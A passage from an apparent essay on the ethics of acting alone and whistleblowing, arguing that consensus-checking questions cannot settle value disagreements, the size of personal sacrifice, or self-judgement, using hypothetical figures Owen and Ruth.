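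They also can't settle disagreements about values, which the unilateralist model leaves out. Owen and a colleague might agree on every fact and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable for the sake of faster medical research. Neither has made an error that a vote could average out. Sagar similarly argues that there is no firm basis for weighing security against accountability when it comes to state secrets. Boot replies that some interests are more fundamental because people need them in order to pursue any others, so a serious threat to security usually outweighs privacy. That ranking doesn't help when both sides appeal to security, for example if Owen thinks that slowing his lab would make the world safer and his colleague thinks it would hand the lead to a less careful rival.

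The questions also don't show how much Ruth should sacrifice. They may support a report that would end her career and lose her $2 million in shares, but people who agree that she is permitted to make it can disagree about whether she has a duty to.

Finally, Ruth may not be able to find out who else has the results without revealing that she is worried about them. She also answers all five questions herself, with the same judgement she is trying to check. She can reduce that problem by giving a lawyer or an independent expert the evidence and asking them to answer the questions before she shares her own answers.
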